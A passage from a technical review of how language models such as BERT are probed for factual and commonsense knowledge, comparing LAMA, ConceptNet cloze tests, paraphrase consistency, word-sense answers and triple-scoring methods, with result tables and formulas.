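BERT-large reached 61.1%. Given "Adriaan Pauw was born in [MASK]", it correctly answered Amsterdam, but it answered Madagascar when the sentence used "is native to" and Luxembourg when the sentence called him "a [MASK]-born person".

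With LAMA's original templates and the restricted choice of answers, BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right. It got 65.7% right under at least one pattern but only 29.5% under all of them, which is just 6 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. How much BERT-large "knows" by this test depends heavily on whether it must be right under every pattern or only one. The strict standard can disqualify a fact because of a single awkward pattern, while the lenient one gives the model about nine chances to guess right by luck. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which also uses many wordings per fact, concludes that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals.

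Some of the inconsistency seems to come from retrieval. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on three relations, with a penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right under every pattern rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Training on the patterns without the penalty produced about three-fifths of this gain. The training supplied no facts about those 25 relations, so BERT-base must already have held the information it used to answer questions about them.

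Consistent answers don't prove recall either. A model that guesses from names could give Italian as Ceccaldi's native language however the prompt is worded. BERT-large wrongly attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under all three patterns that Elazar and colleagues print.

BERT's answers about everyday categories can change when a noun goes from singular to plural. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) tested BERT on hypernymy, the relation between a kind of thing and its broader category, such as robin and bird. They gave it 576 nouns in both the singular ("A robin is a [MASK]") and the plural ("Robins are [MASK]"), with nine categories to choose from. Its first choice for "cars are [MASK]" was "trees". BERT chose the right category for 67.5% of the nouns in the singular, 44.1% in the plural and 36.6% in both.

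BERT did worse than a simpler method, which picked the category whose word2vec vector (one fixed vector per word, like fastText's) was closest to the noun's and got 43.8% right in both forms. BERT did better on pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the exact form "[noun] is a [category]", getting 78.3% right, but Ravichander and colleagues suspect that BERT was largely retrieving phrases it had seen.

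Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, avoided plural questions because BERT's vocabulary splits many plural category names into several tokens. That matters for their list of 25 categories, but it can't explain the answer about cars, because BERT ranked "vehicles" second. A stronger objection is that BERT's score on singular sentences depends on the wording. With free choice of words, BERT scored 30.3% on their 863 nouns using "A(n) [X] is a [MASK]" and 48.3% using "a [MASK], such as a(n) [X]". A failure in one or two sentence forms therefore underestimates what BERT can produce, though it still counts against the idea that BERT applies one general category judgement wherever it is needed.

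### Separating recall, heuristics and guesswork

Later researchers have tried to sort individual answers by how the model reached them. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguish four cases:

- In *generic language modelling*, the model continues a text without completing a fact.
- In *guesswork*, it gives an answer of the right type, but the answer does not hold up across paraphrases. The threshold is a place among the top three words for at least five wordings.
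- In *heuristics recall*, the answer is stable but rests on a clue such as a name. They collected these cases with invented people, about whom no model can have stored anything.
- In *exact fact recall*, the answer is stable and correct, the subject is popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have probably learned the fact, and no filter detects a clue.

They applied this scheme to GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, all left-to-right models. They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study recall. GPT-2 XL probably relied on heuristics for 510 of these, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the facts.

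The labels reflect differences inside the models. A small classifier that saw only measurements of which internal states affected the answer picked the right label 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But the filters show only that the model could have used a heuristic, and it may still have recalled the fact. Saynova and colleagues did not test a masked model, so their proportions can't be applied to BERT.

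Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested their 572-million-parameter left-to-right model on 500 facts, with five candidate answers for each, and varied the wrong candidates. The model picked the right answer for 68.8% of the facts when the wrong candidates came at random from the same relation, and for 55.2% when they were close rivals, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian person. The model could get some of the first set right by broad association alone, but 55.2% is still far above the 20% expected by chance.

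Guessing from names is a much smaller worry for current large models and well-known people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 92.7% of real public figures and claimed to know only 3% to 5% of the control names.

### Is a learned guess knowledge?

Guessing can't account for all of BERT's right answers, and capitals are the clearest case. The naive Bayes classifier of Zhong and colleagues got 0.3% of the one-to-one facts right, while BERT-base got 68.0%. Misleading words made BERT-large lose far fewer of its right answers about capitals than about birthplaces, and its consistency on "capital of" in ParaRel was 92%. BERT has clearly stored something about particular countries and cities, even if that is only a strong association between two names. But this argument doesn't extend far beyond such facts. On LAMA-UHN's T-REx facts as a whole, Zhong and colleagues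 put BERT-base at 21.8%, 2 points below the score for always giving each relation's most common answer.

Another defence is that BERT does guess, but that this shouldn't count against it. BERT had to learn from text that Jean is a French name, and the inference from name to language is usually right. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish testing a model as a tool for extracting information from testing whether it has a general grasp of a relation. The defence works only for the first purpose, where how the model reaches an answer may not matter as long as enough answers are right. Even then, a model that relies on names will fail on people like Ceccaldi, for whom a stored fact would be most useful.

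The defence is stronger for commonsense triples, because they usually concern kinds of things, and people also judge unfamiliar kinds by familiar ones. Someone who has never heard of a siskin will assume that it can fly once told that it is a small finch, and few would call this a lucky guess. But such an inference has to start from the subject. BERT repeatedly answers "wood" when asked what things are made of, even for butter, so its correct answer for a wooden table may not depend on anything it has learned about tables.

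## How weak is recall on commonsense triples?

BERT-large averaged a P@1 of 19.2% over LAMA's 16 ConceptNet relations, and Petroni and colleagues concluded that it retrieves commonsense knowledge "at a similar level to factual knowledge". Kwon and colleagues obtained much lower scores for BERT-large in 2019 and again in 2022, and drew a more negative conclusion. Much of the gap seems to come from how the two groups built their tests.

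### LAMA's commonsense items

Whether 19.2% is weak depends on the comparison. It is well below BERT-large's score on T-REx, but nearly twice its score on Google-RE. The order changes again when the comparison is with the frequency baseline, which ignores the subject (all figures are mean P@1 in percent):

| Source | Frequency baseline | BERT-large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
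| T-REx, all relations | 22.0 | 32.3 | 10.3 |
| T-REx, N-to-M relations only | 22.0 | 24.3 | 2.4 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | 19.2 | 14.4 |

BERT-large scored four times as high as the baseline on ConceptNet and about one and a half times as high on T-REx. Most commonsense relations are N-to-M. A pond, for example, has several uses, and many other things share each of those uses. The fairest comparison is therefore probably with the N-to-M row of T-REx, where BERT-large barely beat the baseline.

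BERT's larger margin over the baseline on ConceptNet shows that it made considerable use of the sentence it was given, but doesn't prove that it knows more about everyday things than about countries and people. The baseline does well on T-REx because a few languages and countries account for many of the answers, whereas ConceptNet's answers are more varied. The ConceptNet sentences may also help the model more, because volunteers wrote them with the answer in place. For example, "Joke would make you want to [MASK]" already calls for a verb that describes a reaction.

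LAMA has no stronger baseline for these items because its relation extractor needs Wikipedia sentences that state the facts, and nobody had matched ConceptNet's triples to such sentences. The remaining comparisons are with language models other than BERT, none of which scored above 6.2%. BERT-base reached 15.6%, which is 3.6 points below BERT-large. On T-REx, the gap between the two was 1.2 points.

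Petroni and colleagues published BERT-large's top five words for ten randomly chosen ConceptNet items. The listed answer ranked first for only one item, "Ravens can [MASK]", where the answer was "fly". It ranked second to fifth for seven others and was missing from the top five for two. But several of the words ranked above it were reasonable. For "Skills can be [MASK]", the top five included "acquired" and "learned" but not the listed answer, "taught". For "A pond is for [MASK]", the model ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" above the listed "fish".

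### Two larger tests

In 2019, Kwon and colleagues tested BERT-base and BERT-large on 37 ConceptNet relations, with one template per relation. In 2022, they tested thirteen models on 32 relations, with several templates for most relations. The 2022 test has about 540,000 samples, roughly 47 times as many as LAMA's ConceptNet part.

Besides BERT, it covers two related families of masked models. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but trained on ten times as much text, and ALBERT saves parameters by sharing them between layers. The first version of ALBERT learned from the same text as BERT and the second from the same text as RoBERTa. The remaining models are left-to-right models from the GPT series. These are the 2022 scores for eight of the thirteen, as macro averages in percent:

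| Model | Parameters | Training text | hits@1 | hits@10 | hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | 16 GB | 6.33 | 18.19 | 37.39 |
| BERT-large | 334 million | 16 GB | 7.35 | 20.04 | 39.63 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, version 1 | 60 million | 16 GB | 3.58 | 11.98 | 26.25 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, version 2 | 60 million | 160 GB | 7.29 | 21.32 | 41.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 334 million | 160 GB | 5.94 | 18.21 | 39.67 |
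| GPT-1 | 119 million | 4 GB | 0.98 | 6.85 | 24.79 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 40 GB | 3.01 | 16.43 | 37.50 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 GB | 3.69 | 18.89 | 44.81 |

Even with a hundred guesses, BERT-large found only about 40% of the listed answers. Its macro-averaged hits@1 was 7.35%, about a tenth of what a perfect model would score. A perfect model would score below 100% because some subjects have several listed answers, but it would still reach roughly 68% or more, based on the average number of answers per subject.

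Kwon and colleagues conclude that masked models learn more commonsense knowledge from more text. The two versions of ALBERT-xlarge support this, since they have the same structure and the second scored about twice as high at hits@1. RoBERTa-large fits the conclusion less well, because it trained on ten times as much text as BERT-large and did no better until *k* reached 100. Model size also has mixed effects. BERT-large beats BERT-base on the macro average at every *k*, but BERT-base is slightly ahead on the micro average, which RelatedTo dominates. The same reversal appeared in 2019 at *k* = 1, 10 and 100.

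GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-large, yet its hits@1 was half as high. Its hits@100 was the highest of all thirteen models, and on the micro average it was already ahead of BERT-large at *k* = 10, with 24.07% to 19.00%. GPT-3's hits@1 may be low partly because a left-to-right model doesn't receive the full stop after the gap as input. BERT does, which indicates that the missing word ends the sentence, while GPT-3 may rank first a word that would continue it, such as an adjective.

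### Scores by relation

BERT-large's macro averages changed little between the two tests. In 2019 they were 7.99% at hits@1, 19.45% at hits@10 and 41.14% at hits@100. The scores for individual relations changed a great deal, as these figures for BERT-large show:

| Relation | Samples, 2022 | hits@1, 2019 | hits@1, 2022 | hits@10, 2022 | hits@100, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsA | 67,208 | 0.41 | 22.32 | 42.51 | 63.06 |
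| MadeOf | 303 | 18.67 | 19.74 | 51.02 | 74.57 |
| CapableOf | 656 | 12.34 | 11.96 | 30.66 | 57.30 |
| Antonym | 3,457 | 28.26 | 10.43 | 25.61 | 43.11 |
| UsedFor | 2,090 | 12.26 | 6.42 | 20.44 | 48.43 |
| RelatedTo | 252,003 | 6.51 | 2.95 | 9.15 | 21.89 |
| Causes | 952 | 10.81 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 5.08 |
| HasPrerequisite | 1,127 | 13.75 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 9.16 |
| AtLocation | 6,532 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 9.30 |
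| PartOf | 2,317 | 24.38 | 0.00 | 7.00 | 26.30 |

In the 2022 column, hits@10 ranges from 51% for MadeOf to less than 1% for Causes. These scores are not a reliable guide to what BERT knows, because BERT-large recalled parts of things in the 2019 test but few if any in the 2022 test. Both tests used the same model and the same release of ConceptNet, so the changes most likely come from the test sentences.

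Some of the printed templates reverse the relation they are meant to test. PartOf triples run from the part to the whole, as in (wheel, part of, car), but only one of the four templates for 2022, "[X] is part of [Y]", keeps that order. The other three, including "[X] has [Y]", reverse it, so the model may have to complete "A wheel has [MASK]" with "car". None of the thirteen models scored above 0.22% at hits@1 on this relation. Two of the three AtLocation templates have a similar fault. The blank stands for something in the subject, but the listed answer is the place where the subject is.

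BERT-large scored 0.11% on DerivedFrom in 2019, when the template had the relation backwards, and 9.27% in 2022, after the direction was corrected. The grammatical articles added in 2022 may have improved the IsA sentences, but the templates for IsA and HasContext seem to have been mixed up. HasContext links a word to the field in which people use it, yet two of its three templates are "[X] is a kind of [Y]" and "[X] is a type of [Y]".

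The measure may have changed as well. Under the 2022 formula, a score cannot fall as *k* grows, because a longer list of guesses includes the shorter one. In 2019, BERT-large's score for HasPrerequisite fell from 13.75% at *k* = 1 to 13.35% at *k* = 5, so Kwon and colleagues must have calculated it differently. A different formula could account for part of the drop on relations with several answers per subject, but hardly for a fall from 13.75% to 0.13%. It can make little difference for PartOf, which has only 1.22 answers per subject on average.

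Faulty templates explain only part of the low average. Taking the better of BERT-large's two scores for each of the 32 relations in the 2022 test raises its average hits@10 from 20.0% to about 24.1%. Even then, three-quarters of the listed answers are outside the model's top ten predictions.

Scores also differ between subjects within a relation. In 2022, Kwon and colleagues plotted BERT-base's probabilities for the antonyms of three words:

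- For "spring", the correct answers came near the top, with much higher probabilities than the other words.
- For "sound", the model found correct answers but ranked a wrong word above them, and the probabilities were close together.
- For "larboard", an old word for the left side of a ship, it found no correct answer in its top hundred and gave all the leading words similar probabilities.

They suggest that training covered the first case well and the last hardly at all. This agrees with the finding on LAMA that BERT was more often right when it was more confident, though three examples can only illustrate the idea.

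### Why the scores are lower than LAMA's

BERT-large's scores of 19.2% on LAMA and 7.35% in the 2022 test measure different things. Nobody has varied the tests' features one at a time, but the two designs suggest some reasons for the gap.

The test sentences are probably the main reason recall is weaker in Kwon and colleagues' tests than on LAMA. Each LAMA sentence suits its answer because a volunteer wrote the two together, whereas Kwon and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of subjects into the same few patterns. Choosing the most natural result, as they did in 2022, can't help if every pattern suits the triple badly. For instance, "The effect of [X] is that [Y]" needs a whole clause after "that", but the answer is a single word.

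LAMA's procedure also filters the triples, because a triple can enter the benchmark only if some volunteer's sentence contains both of its words. This favours facts that people find easy to put into a sentence. The larger test includes many triples that perhaps nobody has ever expressed in such a sentence.

A third difference is the mix of relations. Kwon and colleagues include several that concern the history or form of words, such as EtymologicallyRelatedTo and FormOf, but these don't seem to explain the gap in scores. LAMA's ten published samples come from ten relations about things and actions. BERT-large averaged 7.9% at hits@1 on those ten relations in 2019, and 4.4% on the eight of them that the 2022 test covers.

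Scoring makes some difference, but adjusting for the limit on hits@1 would raise BERT-large's score only from 7.35% to about 11%. The candidate words also differ, since Kwon and colleagues describe no restriction like LAMA's shared vocabulary. With more candidates, the right answer is less likely to rank first, though the extra words matter only when one of them outranks it.

The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that LAMA overstated BERT's commonsense knowledge, but they show how much BERT's recall depends on whether the sentence it is given suits the fact.

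### The same materials for every subject

Among relations with more than 50 samples, MadeOf had the highest hits@10 for every masked model in the 2022 study, with BERT-base reaching 53%. But BERT-base often predicted the same materials for different subjects. When Kwon and colleagues recorded its top ten words for each of 100 subjects, "wood", "metal" and "glass" were in the top ten for more than 70 of them, and its first choice for butter was "wood".

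They describe this as a confusion of two distributions. For a subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o*, accurate predictions of what things are made of should follow the conditional distribution $p(o \mid s, r)$, which depends on the subject. BERT's predictions looked more like the marginal distribution $p(o \mid r)$, which reflects how common each material is across all subjects. Cao and colleagues found the same kind of prompt bias in templates about people and places.

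BERT can score high on this relation while repeating its answers because many things are made of wood, metal or glass. A fixed list of ten common materials might do nearly as well. Neither study by Kwon and colleagues reports a score for such a list, so it is unclear how many of BERT's correct answers on this relation depended on the subject.

Repetition in a top ten is not strong evidence of poor recall. ConceptNet lists only 1.16 materials per subject on average, so even a perfect model has to fill eight or nine of the ten places with something else, and common materials are a sensible choice. A better test is whether the right material comes first. It did for about 18% of subjects with BERT-base and about 20% with BERT-large. The answer for butter clearly fails this test, because "wood" came first.

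Other models showed the same repetition. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Repositories* (2020), an anonymous workshop version of the study, reports that the repetition decreases somewhat as models get larger but does not disappear. The 2022 study, which added RoBERTa and the GPT models, found that neither greater size nor more training text solved the problem.

The finding from MadeOf does not extend to commonsense relations in general. If BERT-large ignored the subject everywhere, it could not have scored four times as high as LAMA's frequency baseline. Loureiro and Jorge (2022), in *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They removed one source of confusion by extending BERT to predict a particular sense of a word, and tested it on triples from WordNet (a dictionary database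 that separates the senses of each word), Wikidata and ConceptNet. They found that language models learn non-trivial commonsense knowledge across many relations, and do so better than comparable methods based on word similarity.

### Opposite relations, similar answers

The other diagnostic test by Kwon and colleagues compares a model's answers for a relation and its opposite. If $T_k(s, r)$ is the set of the model's top *k* words for subject *s* under relation *r*, and *r′* is the opposite relation, the overlap is

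$$\text{overlap@}k = \frac{|\,T_k(s, r) \cap T_k(s, r')\,|}{k}$$

The workshop version prints BERT-base's answers for two words. The model's top ten predictions for a synonym of "move" were "move", "go", "break", "turn", "run", "yield", "function", "fall", "throw" and "play". Its top ten for an antonym also began with "move" and "go", and shared six words in total with the synonym list. No word such as "stay" or "stop" appeared. For "trust", the two lists had eight words in common.

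Across all subjects in the 2022 test, 41% of BERT-large's top ten words for synonyms were also in its top ten for antonyms, down from 65% in 2019. The fall probably reflects the prompts more than the model, since the overlap depends partly on how similar the two prompts are. The 2019 templates, "[X] and [Y] are same" and "[X] and [Y] are opposite", differed by one word. The 2022 test used more varied wordings for each relation and included only subjects that had answers for both.

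Some overlap is also harmless, because a word's synonyms and antonyms usually concern the same topic and most of the top ten has to be filler. A more informative measure is how often a prompt for one relation returns the listed answers for the other. The next table gives these figures for BERT-large in 2022. The last column covers all subjects of the relation, including many with no listed answer for the opposite one, so comparisons with it are approximate.

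| Prompt | Listed answers of the opposite relation in the top ten | Listed correct answers in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 32.2% | 27.7% |
| Antonym | 17.5% | 25.6% |

The antonym prompt works to some extent, since it brings up more antonyms than synonyms, but the synonym prompt brings up antonyms at least as often as synonyms. The 2019 test showed the same pattern. BERT seems to respond to the word "opposite" but hardly to "same". This may be because people seldom write "X and Y are the same" about true synonyms. They write it about things a reader might think are different, such as men and women, and ConceptNet may well list these as antonyms.

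Kwon and colleagues observe that bigger models and more training text generally raised the rate of these errors along with the rate of correct answers. For example, RoBERTa-base included 12.2% of the listed antonyms in its top ten predictions for the synonym prompt, while RoBERTa-large included 30.9%. This would be expected if the models improved more at finding words related to the subject than at telling the relations apart.

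Kwon and colleagues also compared three relations with their negations. The table below shows BERT-large's overlap in 2022 and the number of subjects, which is calculated from the published percentages and their standard errors.

| Pair | Subjects | overlap@1 | overlap@10 | overlap@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym / Antonym | about 2,500 | 37.0% | 41.1% | 46.1% |
| HasProperty / NotHasProperty | 43 | 23.3% | 20.5% | 31.9% |
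| Desires / NotDesires | 19 | 21.1% | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| CapableOf / NotCapableOf | 5 | 40.0% | 56.0% | 73.6% |

These three pairs are weaker evidence about relations. The same answer can be correct for both relations in a pair. For example, ConceptNet lists "pregnant" as something a person wants to be and as something a person doesn't want to be. The prompts also differ mainly in the word "not", which BERT handles badly even when it recalls the fact.

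The CapableOf figures deserve particular caution because a single subject changes overlap@1 by 20 points. BERT-base scored 0% and BERT-large 40%, a difference of two subjects.

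## Can a cloze test with many right answers measure commonsense?

A pond has many uses, but LAMA lists "fish" as the answer to "A pond is for [MASK]". BERT-large's five most probable words were "swimming" (27%), "fishing" (25%), "bathing" (14%), "fish" (6%) and "recreation" (5%). All five are sensible, and "fishing" is arguably better than "fish", since the relation is UsedFor. If many items are like this one, commonsense scores are low partly because the answer key leaves out sensible answers.

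BERT-large's top prediction matched the answer key for one of the ten ConceptNet samples from Petroni and colleagues. A lenient reader could accept its predictions for eight of the other nine, including "disease" for what a virus causes (the key has "infection") and "patience" for what typing requires (the key has "speed"). Only "cry", for what a joke makes you want to do, looks wrong. But ten items are too few for a corrected score, and lenient marking gives credit for vague words that would suit many subjects.

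### The ceiling for a perfectly informed model

Suppose that a gap has *m* equally good answers and that the knowledge base lists *L* of them. A perfectly informed model ranks all *m* above every wrong word, but it can't know which ones the volunteers happened to enter. LAMA tests each listed answer after removing the other listed ones, which leaves *m* − *L* unlisted rivals. On average, the model scores

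$$\text{P@1} = \frac{1}{m - L + 1}$$

If "swimming", "fishing", "bathing" and "fish" are equally good answers and only "fish" is on the answer list, the ceiling for P@1 is 25%. The ceiling is 33% with two of the four listed, 50% with three, and 100% with all four. P@10 is 100% in every case, because all four words fit in the top ten.

A model could beat this ceiling by learning which answer people tend to write first. Masked training encourages that, but the higher score would reflect skill at predicting what volunteers write rather than knowledge of ponds.

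The same reasoning explains much less of the low scores that Kwon and colleagues reported in 2022. If a gap has *m* equally good answers, a perfectly informed model would find on average *k*/*m* of the listed answers at hits@*k*, up to 100%. With 14 good answers per gap, it would score about 7% at hits@1, as BERT-large did. But it would score 71% at hits@10 and 100% at hits@100, while BERT-large scored only 20% and 40%. For a perfectly informed model to score 40% at hits@100, each gap would need about 250 equally good one-word answers. That is conceivable for RelatedTo, but not for what things are made of. Most of the listed answers that BERT-large missed at hits@100 therefore need another explanation, such as the faulty templates or gaps in what it learned.

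### Missing, wrong and overlong entries

ConceptNet has gaps. *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021) compares it with SWOW, a network of words that people associate with one another. Among the roughly 71,000 entries that appear in both, ConceptNet has 691,000 connections and SWOW has 1.5 million. The difference suggests that ConceptNet leaves out many of the connections people make, but it doesn't measure how many triples are missing, because many associations aren't the kind of fact that LAMA tests.

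Wrong entries in ConceptNet are a smaller problem. For *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020), crowdworkers judged 3,000 random ConceptNet triples. They accepted 88.6% as always or likely true, rejected 7.5% and could not judge the rest. If LAMA's items are of similar quality, wrong entries would lower a perfect model's score by about a tenth, but BERT-large failed on about four-fifths of the items.

The one-token rule removes many facts. In a widely used set of 100,000 ConceptNet triples, the subjects and objects average 2.85 words, according to *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context* (2019). The rule probably affects relations between events most, because people usually describe an event with a phrase. It could raise BERT's scores, since longer answers would be harder to produce, but its overall effect on them is unclear.

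Qasemi, Kezar and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing*, tried a more forgiving measure. Instead of requiring an exact match, they averaged the similarity between the vectors of the model's suggestions $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and the vector of the expected word *x*:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos(w_i, x)$$

For "Leopards have [MASK] on their bodies", RoBERTa suggested "scars", "tattoos", "spots", "scales" and "hair", which scored only 0.20. This measure would give "fishing" some credit on the pond item. But it rewards any word on the right topic, whether or not it makes the sentence true, and "swimming" could still score badly because it isn't much like "fish". Qasemi and colleagues also point out that a low score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison, because many cloze items are unreasonably hard.

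### When every right answer counts

Facts about countries and people make a cleaner test, because their answer lists can be nearly complete. In *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023) used seven LAMA relations in which a subject can have several objects, such as a country's neighbours or the instruments a musician plays. For about 200 fairly well-known subjects per relation, they collected all the objects listed in Wikidata. They then took BERT-large's 500 most probable words and removed those of the wrong type.

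With the best of 50 prompts for each relation, BERT-large's top prediction was a right answer 73% of the time on average, compared with a P@1 of 24.3% on LAMA's N-to-M relations. The difference comes partly from accepting any right answer, but also from better prompts, better-known subjects and the removal of words of the wrong type.

BERT-large was much worse at finding all the answers. Singhania and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of returned objects that are right) with recall (the share of right objects returned). F1 averaged 61.3% even with the best possible cut-off for each subject's list, and 49.5% with cut-offs learned in advance. About 28% of the right objects never appeared among the candidates. For people's occupations, the first choice was right 59% of the time (P@1), but the best possible F1 was only 33%, because BERT mostly offered common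 professions. The usual scoring therefore overlooks some correct answers, but scoring complete lists also reveals failures that P@1 does not.

Nobody can write out every use of a pond, so this method doesn't carry over directly to commonsense.

### Answering with word senses

Loureiro and Jorge addressed two other faults of the test, ambiguous words and the one-token limit. Their model, SynBERT, can answer with any of the roughly 117,000 senses in WordNet, many of which have names of several words. For each sense, they averaged BERT-large's internal vectors over the sense's dictionary definition and sentences that use the word in that sense. Without training BERT further, they then fitted a linear map from these vectors to BERT's vocabulary vectors, using ordinary words that had both.

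The prompt "A mouse is made of [MASK]" shows the effect. Ordinary BERT predicts "wood", "clay" and "bone". SynBERT predicts "round bone", "bone" and "leg" when the subject is the rodent. Its top prediction is a kind of plastic when the subject is the computer device. But for the sense "a quiet or timid person", all three predictions are kinds of wood.

SenseLAMA, their test, has 52,000 items from WordNet, Wikidata and ConceptNet. The ConceptNet items reuse the volunteers' sentences, and a program assigned the senses. An easier core version keeps only items whose subject and answer are both among 4,960 common senses, and ranks the answer against those senses alone. These are the ConceptNet scores in percent, with the subject's definition placed in front of each sentence:

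| Relation | Core items | P@1, core | P@10, core | All items | P@10, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadeOf | 18 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 42 | 33.3 |
| PartOf | 33 | 36.4 | 75.8 | 80 | 37.5 |
| MotivatedByGoal | 37 | 29.7 | 67.6 | 104 | 29.8 |
| IsA | 120 | 27.5 | 62.5 | 512 | 27.3 |
| HasA | 48 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 97 | 23.7 |
| AtLocation | 328 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 1,004 | 19.8 |
| CapableOf | 48 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 123 | 13.8 |
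| Desires | 13 | 7.7 | 23.1 | 28 | 3.6 |
| UsedFor | 162 | 7.4 | 36.4 | 661 | 15.1 |
| Causes | 38 | 5.3 | 34.2 | 224 | 12.1 |
| HasProperty | 47 | 4.3 | 38.3 | 157 | 9.6 |
| HasPrerequisite | 50 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 165 | 13.9 |
| HasSubevent | 57 | 3.5 | 19.3 | 205 | 5.4 |
| CausesDesire | 14 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 52 | 5.8 |
| ReceivesAction | 19 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 44 | 0.0 |
| All ConceptNet | 1,032 | 13.9 | 43.5 | 3,541 | 18.1 |

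PartOf ranks near the top, although BERT-large scored zero on it at hits@1 in the 2022 test, which used largely reversed templates. UsedFor rises from 7% at P@1 to 36% at P@10, as one would expect if many items, like the pond example, have several right answers. Loureiro and Jorge consider P@10 the more representative measure for this reason.

The hardest relations in the full test were ReceivesAction (what people do to a thing), Desires, CausesDesire and HasSubevent (what happens during an event). Of these, the HasSubevent result is based on the most items, 205. For ReceivesAction, even the top 1,000 senses contained only 20% of the answers. The format may partly explain this, since "Skills can be [MASK]" requires the form "taught", while a WordNet sense covers every form of "teach".

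Core P@1 was 31.3% for WordNet's relations, such as categories and opposites, and 13.9% for ConceptNet's. BERT therefore still scored low on commonsense with word senses specified. The scores may underestimate what BERT learned, because it wasn't trained to give senses as answers.

Loureiro and Jorge also compared SynBERT with a method that ignores the relation and picks the sense whose vector is nearest to the subject's. Without definitions in the prompt, SynBERT reached a P@1 of 10.2% on the core ConceptNet items, and the nearest-vector method reached 3.1%. On WordNet's relations, the nearest-vector method did better, with 26.1% against SynBERT's 21.2%. BERT was therefore using information from the commonsense sentences beyond the similarity of subject and answer.

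### Recognising a true triple

Another way to avoid the problem of many answers is to give the model a complete triple and ask whether it is true, but BERT does badly when asked directly. Singhania and colleagues tried prompts such as "Italy and France share a border? Answer: [MASK]" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". BERT-large favoured "yes" for almost everything, and F1 fell to 8%.

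Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, used BERT-large's word probabilities instead. Their score is based on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the object becomes once the model sees the subject. For a subject *h*, relation *r* and object *t*, it is

$$\text{PMI}(t, h \mid r) = \log p(t \mid h, r) - \log p(t \mid r)$$

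Hiding the object gives the first term, and hiding the subject as well gives the second. If BERT gives "milk" a probability of 2% for "Butter is made of [MASK]" and 0.1% when "butter" is hidden too, the score for "milk" is log 20, or about 3.0. If "wood" has a probability of 20% in both cases, its score is 0. "Milk" scores higher than "wood", even though BERT gives "wood" a higher probability, because the subtraction removes the effect of the template alone.

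The full method multiplies the first term by a weight λ, and averages this score with one for predicting the subject from the object. To score a phrase of more than one word, such as "pet store", it hides both words, fills in the more probable one, predicts the other and multiplies the two probabilities. To turn each triple into a sentence, the researchers generated several candidates and kept the one to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability.

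The researchers tested the method on 2,400 triples. Half came from ConceptNet, and the rest were false triples made by replacing one part of a true triple at random. Without training on ConceptNet, the method reached an F1 of 78.8%. Three models trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples scored 79.4%, 89.0% and 89.2%. But a system that called every triple true would score 66.7% on this test, so BERT beat that baseline by about 12 points. When the researchers strung the words of each triple together, as in "ferret at location pet store", the score was 68.8%.

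The researchers also had the models rank 3,000 candidate triples from Wikipedia. Two people rated each model's top 100 from 0 to 4, where 3 means "sometimes true". BERT's averaged 3.00, and the trained models' averaged 2.50 to 2.61. The trained models had apparently learned much that was specific to ConceptNet. BERT's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used these ratings to choose λ.

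Recognising a triple shows that the model connects its parts more strongly than it connects a mismatched set. This can reveal an association that never ranks first in a cloze test, and it doesn't penalise the model for associating a pond with several uses. But recognising a triple is much easier than naming the object, because the model doesn't have to pick "milk" from 30,000 tokens. Randomly altered triples are often absurd, so a model could reject many of them just because their words belong to different topics. A high score would be better evidence of a stored relation if the false triples were close to the truth, such as (butter, made of, cheese).

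In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) also warn about random wrong answers. They pair each right answer with plausible wrong ones, and define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Under this definition, a model gets full marks for the pond if every good use outranks every bad one, regardless of the order within each group. They tested three left-to-right models on about 1,700 factual questions, taking the wrong answers from the models' own attempts and scoring answers with a small classifier trained on the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So left-to-right models, at least, can fail to name an answer even when their internal states contain information that identifies it.

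### Questions with one right answer

NumerSense, a test of everyday facts about numbers, avoids most of these problems. In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) took sentences from the Open Mind collection, the source of LAMA's commonsense sentences, that contained a number word. They removed or repaired the faulty ones and kept only those that every checker accepted. A typical item is "A bird usually has [MASK] legs". The model ranks only twelve words, "zero" to "ten" and "no", so the list always includes a right answer, and there is almost always only one.

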